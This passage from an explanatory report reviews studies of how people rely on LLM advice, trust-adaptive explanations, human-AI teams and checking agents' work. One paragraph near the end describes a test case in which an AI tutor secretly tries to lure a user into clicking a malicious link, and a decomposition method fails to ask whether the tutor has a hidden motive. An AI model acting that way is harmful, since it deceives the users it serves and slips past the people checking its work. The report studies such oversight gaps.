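Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of encouraging people to engage with an LLM's advice. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

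One group saw the plain advice. A second saw a reminder to verify it at the end of every piece of advice. A third saw highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, in pink below about 61% and in red below about 37%. The fourth saw the model's reasoning without its answer, so on the jars they had to do the last step of the calculation themselves.

The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, any move towards the AI's estimate counts as following the advice.

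| | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: followed bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

The drawback is clearest when the answer is withheld. In the jar task, people followed bad advice 28 points less often, but they also followed good advice 24 points less often, presumably because many decided that the sum wasn't worth doing. Highlighting had a similar effect on the logic questions. People followed bad advice 18 points less often and good advice 14 points less often, although the drop for good advice could be due to chance.

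The plain reminder did best on the logic questions. It was the same whether the advice was good or bad, so it presumably worked by making people read more carefully. The evidence that it helped is thin, because each person answered only two logic questions and the result was barely significant (p = 0.04). The researchers made 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, so one result like this could easily turn up by chance. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a reminder they see every day.

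No intervention significantly improved people's final answers. Across all four groups, people got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% with the AI's advice. They would have got 50% right by always following the AI, and 62.1% by choosing the correct answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

People's confidence was also a poor guide to how well they had judged the advice. On the logic questions, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had decided well. Highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and they took longer to read it. Withholding the answer slowed them further. These results suggest that spending longer on an answer doesn't show that a person has judged it better.

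### Responding to the user's level of trust

Those interventions treated every user alike, although some people need encouragement to accept advice and others need a reason to hesitate. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to give each person whichever they needed. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. Each participant worked through 30 problems in a row, and after each one they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

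These ratings predicted whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. When a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

The researchers then had the AI add a supporting explanation when trust was below 5. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons the AI might be wrong. Both improved people's decisions at those moments. Showing the same explanations on every problem worked less well, and the doctors became less accurate when they always saw supporting explanations. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high, but a message claiming that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

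Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but one used Llama 3.1, a small language model, with 30 people in each group. When trust was low, people rejected 44.4% of its right answers with the adaptive explanations and 65.1% without them. When trust was high, they accepted 42.4% of its wrong answers with the explanations and 56.4% without them.

The combined figures suggest that people's judgement also improved. Across all the moments of low or high trust, people without the explanations followed right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With the explanations, the gap was 31.8 points. This comparison matters because pushing people towards the AI at some moments and away from it at others could produce both changes without improving judgement.

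The method depends on knowing how much someone trusts the AI, and outside an experiment few people will rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried five ways of inferring trust from the history of each session. The estimates correlated only moderately with the trust people reported (0.25 to 0.51). In detecting moments of high or low trust, none of the five scored above 0.50 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1. One would score 0.50 if it found half of those moments and half of the moments it flagged were wrong. Even these results relied on information about which answers had been right, which a chatbot usually lacks.

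Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may also be deserved. After 20 good letters, the tenant is right to trust her chatbot with the next one, and an objection would only tempt her to reject it. A single trust rating can't distinguish between her letters and her plugs. The system could do so by raising doubts specifically about photographs of cables, without having to guess her state of mind.

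A company that can tell when its users are doubtful could also manipulate them by showing them only the reasons to agree. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

### When people and AI do better together

Even a careful user can improve on an AI's answers only if she can recognise some of its mistakes and give a better answer herself. Three studies from 2026 differ widely on how often users do this.

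Xu and colleagues analysed 122 questions from among those where GPT-5-mini was least confident, and found little benefit from people's judgement. People saw two suggested answers. They adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model's main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Some of the adoptions in the second group were harmless, because one of the two suggestions could be right even if the main answer was wrong. But when the main answer was wrong, people who rejected the suggestions were right only 28.9% of the time, so more suspicion would have helped them little.

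*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament for 23 experienced players in nine teams. For each round, each team chose two AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one type of question, the players agreed on an answer, saw what their two agents proposed, and then gave a final answer. These final answers were right 81.7% of the time, while someone who always knew which of the two agents to believe would have been right 77.6% of the time.

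In the third study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt cases. A court grants a default judgment when the person being sued never responds, so nobody is there to point out faults in the claim. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on a file that averages 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment entirely.

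Half of the students used an assistant, built on GPT-4.1, that gave a recommendation on each legal requirement and linked it to quotes and tables in the file. These students were more accurate and 26% faster, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They rejected 94% of the requests for more money than the original complaint allowed, compared with 61% for students without the assistant.

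| | People alone | AI alone | Together | What people could check against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues: hard questions on many subjects | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% | Short explanations, and the web if they chose to search |
| Gor and colleagues: trivia | 42.8% | 59.4% (one agent picked at random) | 81.7% | Their own expertise, the clues and a second AI |
| Worledge and colleagues: court files (average over seven requirements) | 88% | 93% | 94% | Quotes linked to the file |

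The trivia players had the most to add. The organisers designed the questions so that people and AIs could make up for each other's weaknesses, which won't always be possible in ordinary work. When players relied on their own knowledge to revise an answer, they were right 92.4% of the time. They could also compare two agents and learned which ones to believe. When the agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% later. The agents' confidence scores were much less useful, since players who followed them were right only 52.3% of the time.

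A second AI could also mislead teams. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

The law students were new to this kind of review and got no such feedback, but they could check a recommendation with little effort. Their largest gains came on requirements that meant searching many pages for one fact. The assistant cut errors by 62% on the requirement about the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. Following a link to a sentence is much quicker than finding it, so these gains are what the maze experiments would predict. Xu and colleagues noticed the same pattern when they read through their results. Suggestions helped when they pointed people to the relevant part of a long text, and did harm when people used them to avoid tedious work.

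The court study gives stronger evidence that the assistant helped the students than that the students improved on the assistant. Students working with the assistant did about one percentage point better than the assistant alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. Assisted students also accepted some wrong recommendations on matters that unassisted students got right.

### Checking an agent's work

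An agent carries out a series of actions, so its user can step in at several points. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied two of these points with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. An LLM agent first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could correct the plan, the actions or both.

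Involving people helped repair bad plans and fix mistakes during the work, but it did not make their trust match whether the result was right. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Taking part was also mentally demanding and made people less confident in their decisions, and on some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

A user can approve a sensible plan and still know little about the result. The tenant would be right to approve a plan to read her lease, list the repairs her landlord owes her and write to him, but she couldn't tell from the plan that a page would fail to open while the agent was reading.

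Asking her to approve every action has the opposite problem. Suppose a job takes 40 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. There is a 55% chance that the job contains at least one mistake. But 49 of every 50 approval requests will be for steps that are fine, so she will soon learn to click through them. It makes more sense to interrupt her only before actions where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, such as sending the letter or making a payment. He et al. likewise conclude that designers should fit the user's involvement to the task and the person.

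She also has to decide when to let an agent act without checking its work first. Teams in the trivia tournament faced a version of this decision. On buzzer questions, an agent could answer for the whole team before anyone saw its answer, and a wrong answer could lose points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game, and one team did so after its agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a question about Christ.

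Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on. Together, these eight gained 79% of the extra points that someone could have gained by knowing in advance what each agent would do. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than ideal, often after the agent had already lost points. Players could respond only because they heard within seconds whether an answer was right, whereas the tenant might not learn for months that a letter left out a repair.

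### When the work is beyond the user's skill

People increasingly give AI work they could not do themselves, so they can't check it by redoing it. One remedy is to split the work into pieces they can handle. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide each question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. The model then combined all the answers.

| Kind of question | People alone | With the question split up |
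| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts that take several searches | 45% | 55% |
| Long stories | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 8.3% |
| Whether an AI is behaving suspiciously | above zero in each of three tests | 0% |

Some of these groups had only about a dozen questions, so the figures are rough. Splitting helped when each piece could be answered on its own, as with a chain of facts to look up. It failed on science questions, where the solver had to consider many constraints at once. On some of these, the model was confident about every piece and passed none to a person, but the final answer was wrong.

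The last row shows a different danger. A person who lets an AI decide what needs checking may answer every question correctly without being asked the most important one. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor had a hidden motive.

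A user can also check the facts that an argument relies on, even if she couldn't have made the argument herself, as the tenant does when she compares a quoted clause with her lease. The court study suggests that this works best when the decision depends on finding a fact. Tracing who had owned a debt took more reasoning, and the assistant's effects on speed and accuracy for that requirement were not statistically significant.

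People can test some work without following how the AI produced it. Someone who can't read code can still enter last month's bills into a new budgeting program and see whether the total matches her bank statement. One matching month doesn't show that the program handles refunds correctly, so she should also test the unusual cases she knows about. She could also ask a second AI to check the work. Agreement between two models is some evidence, but models from different companies often fail on the same items, and both might misread the same clause in a document.

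Omissions are the hardest mistakes to find in any of these ways, because there is nothing to click on for a repair that the letter leaves out. The tenant could read a few pages of the lease herself and check whether the letter covers everything in them. If the lease has ten pages and the agent skipped five, she has a 78% chance of finding at least one skipped page by reading two at random. If it skipped only one, her chance is 20%, and she would have to read all ten to be certain.
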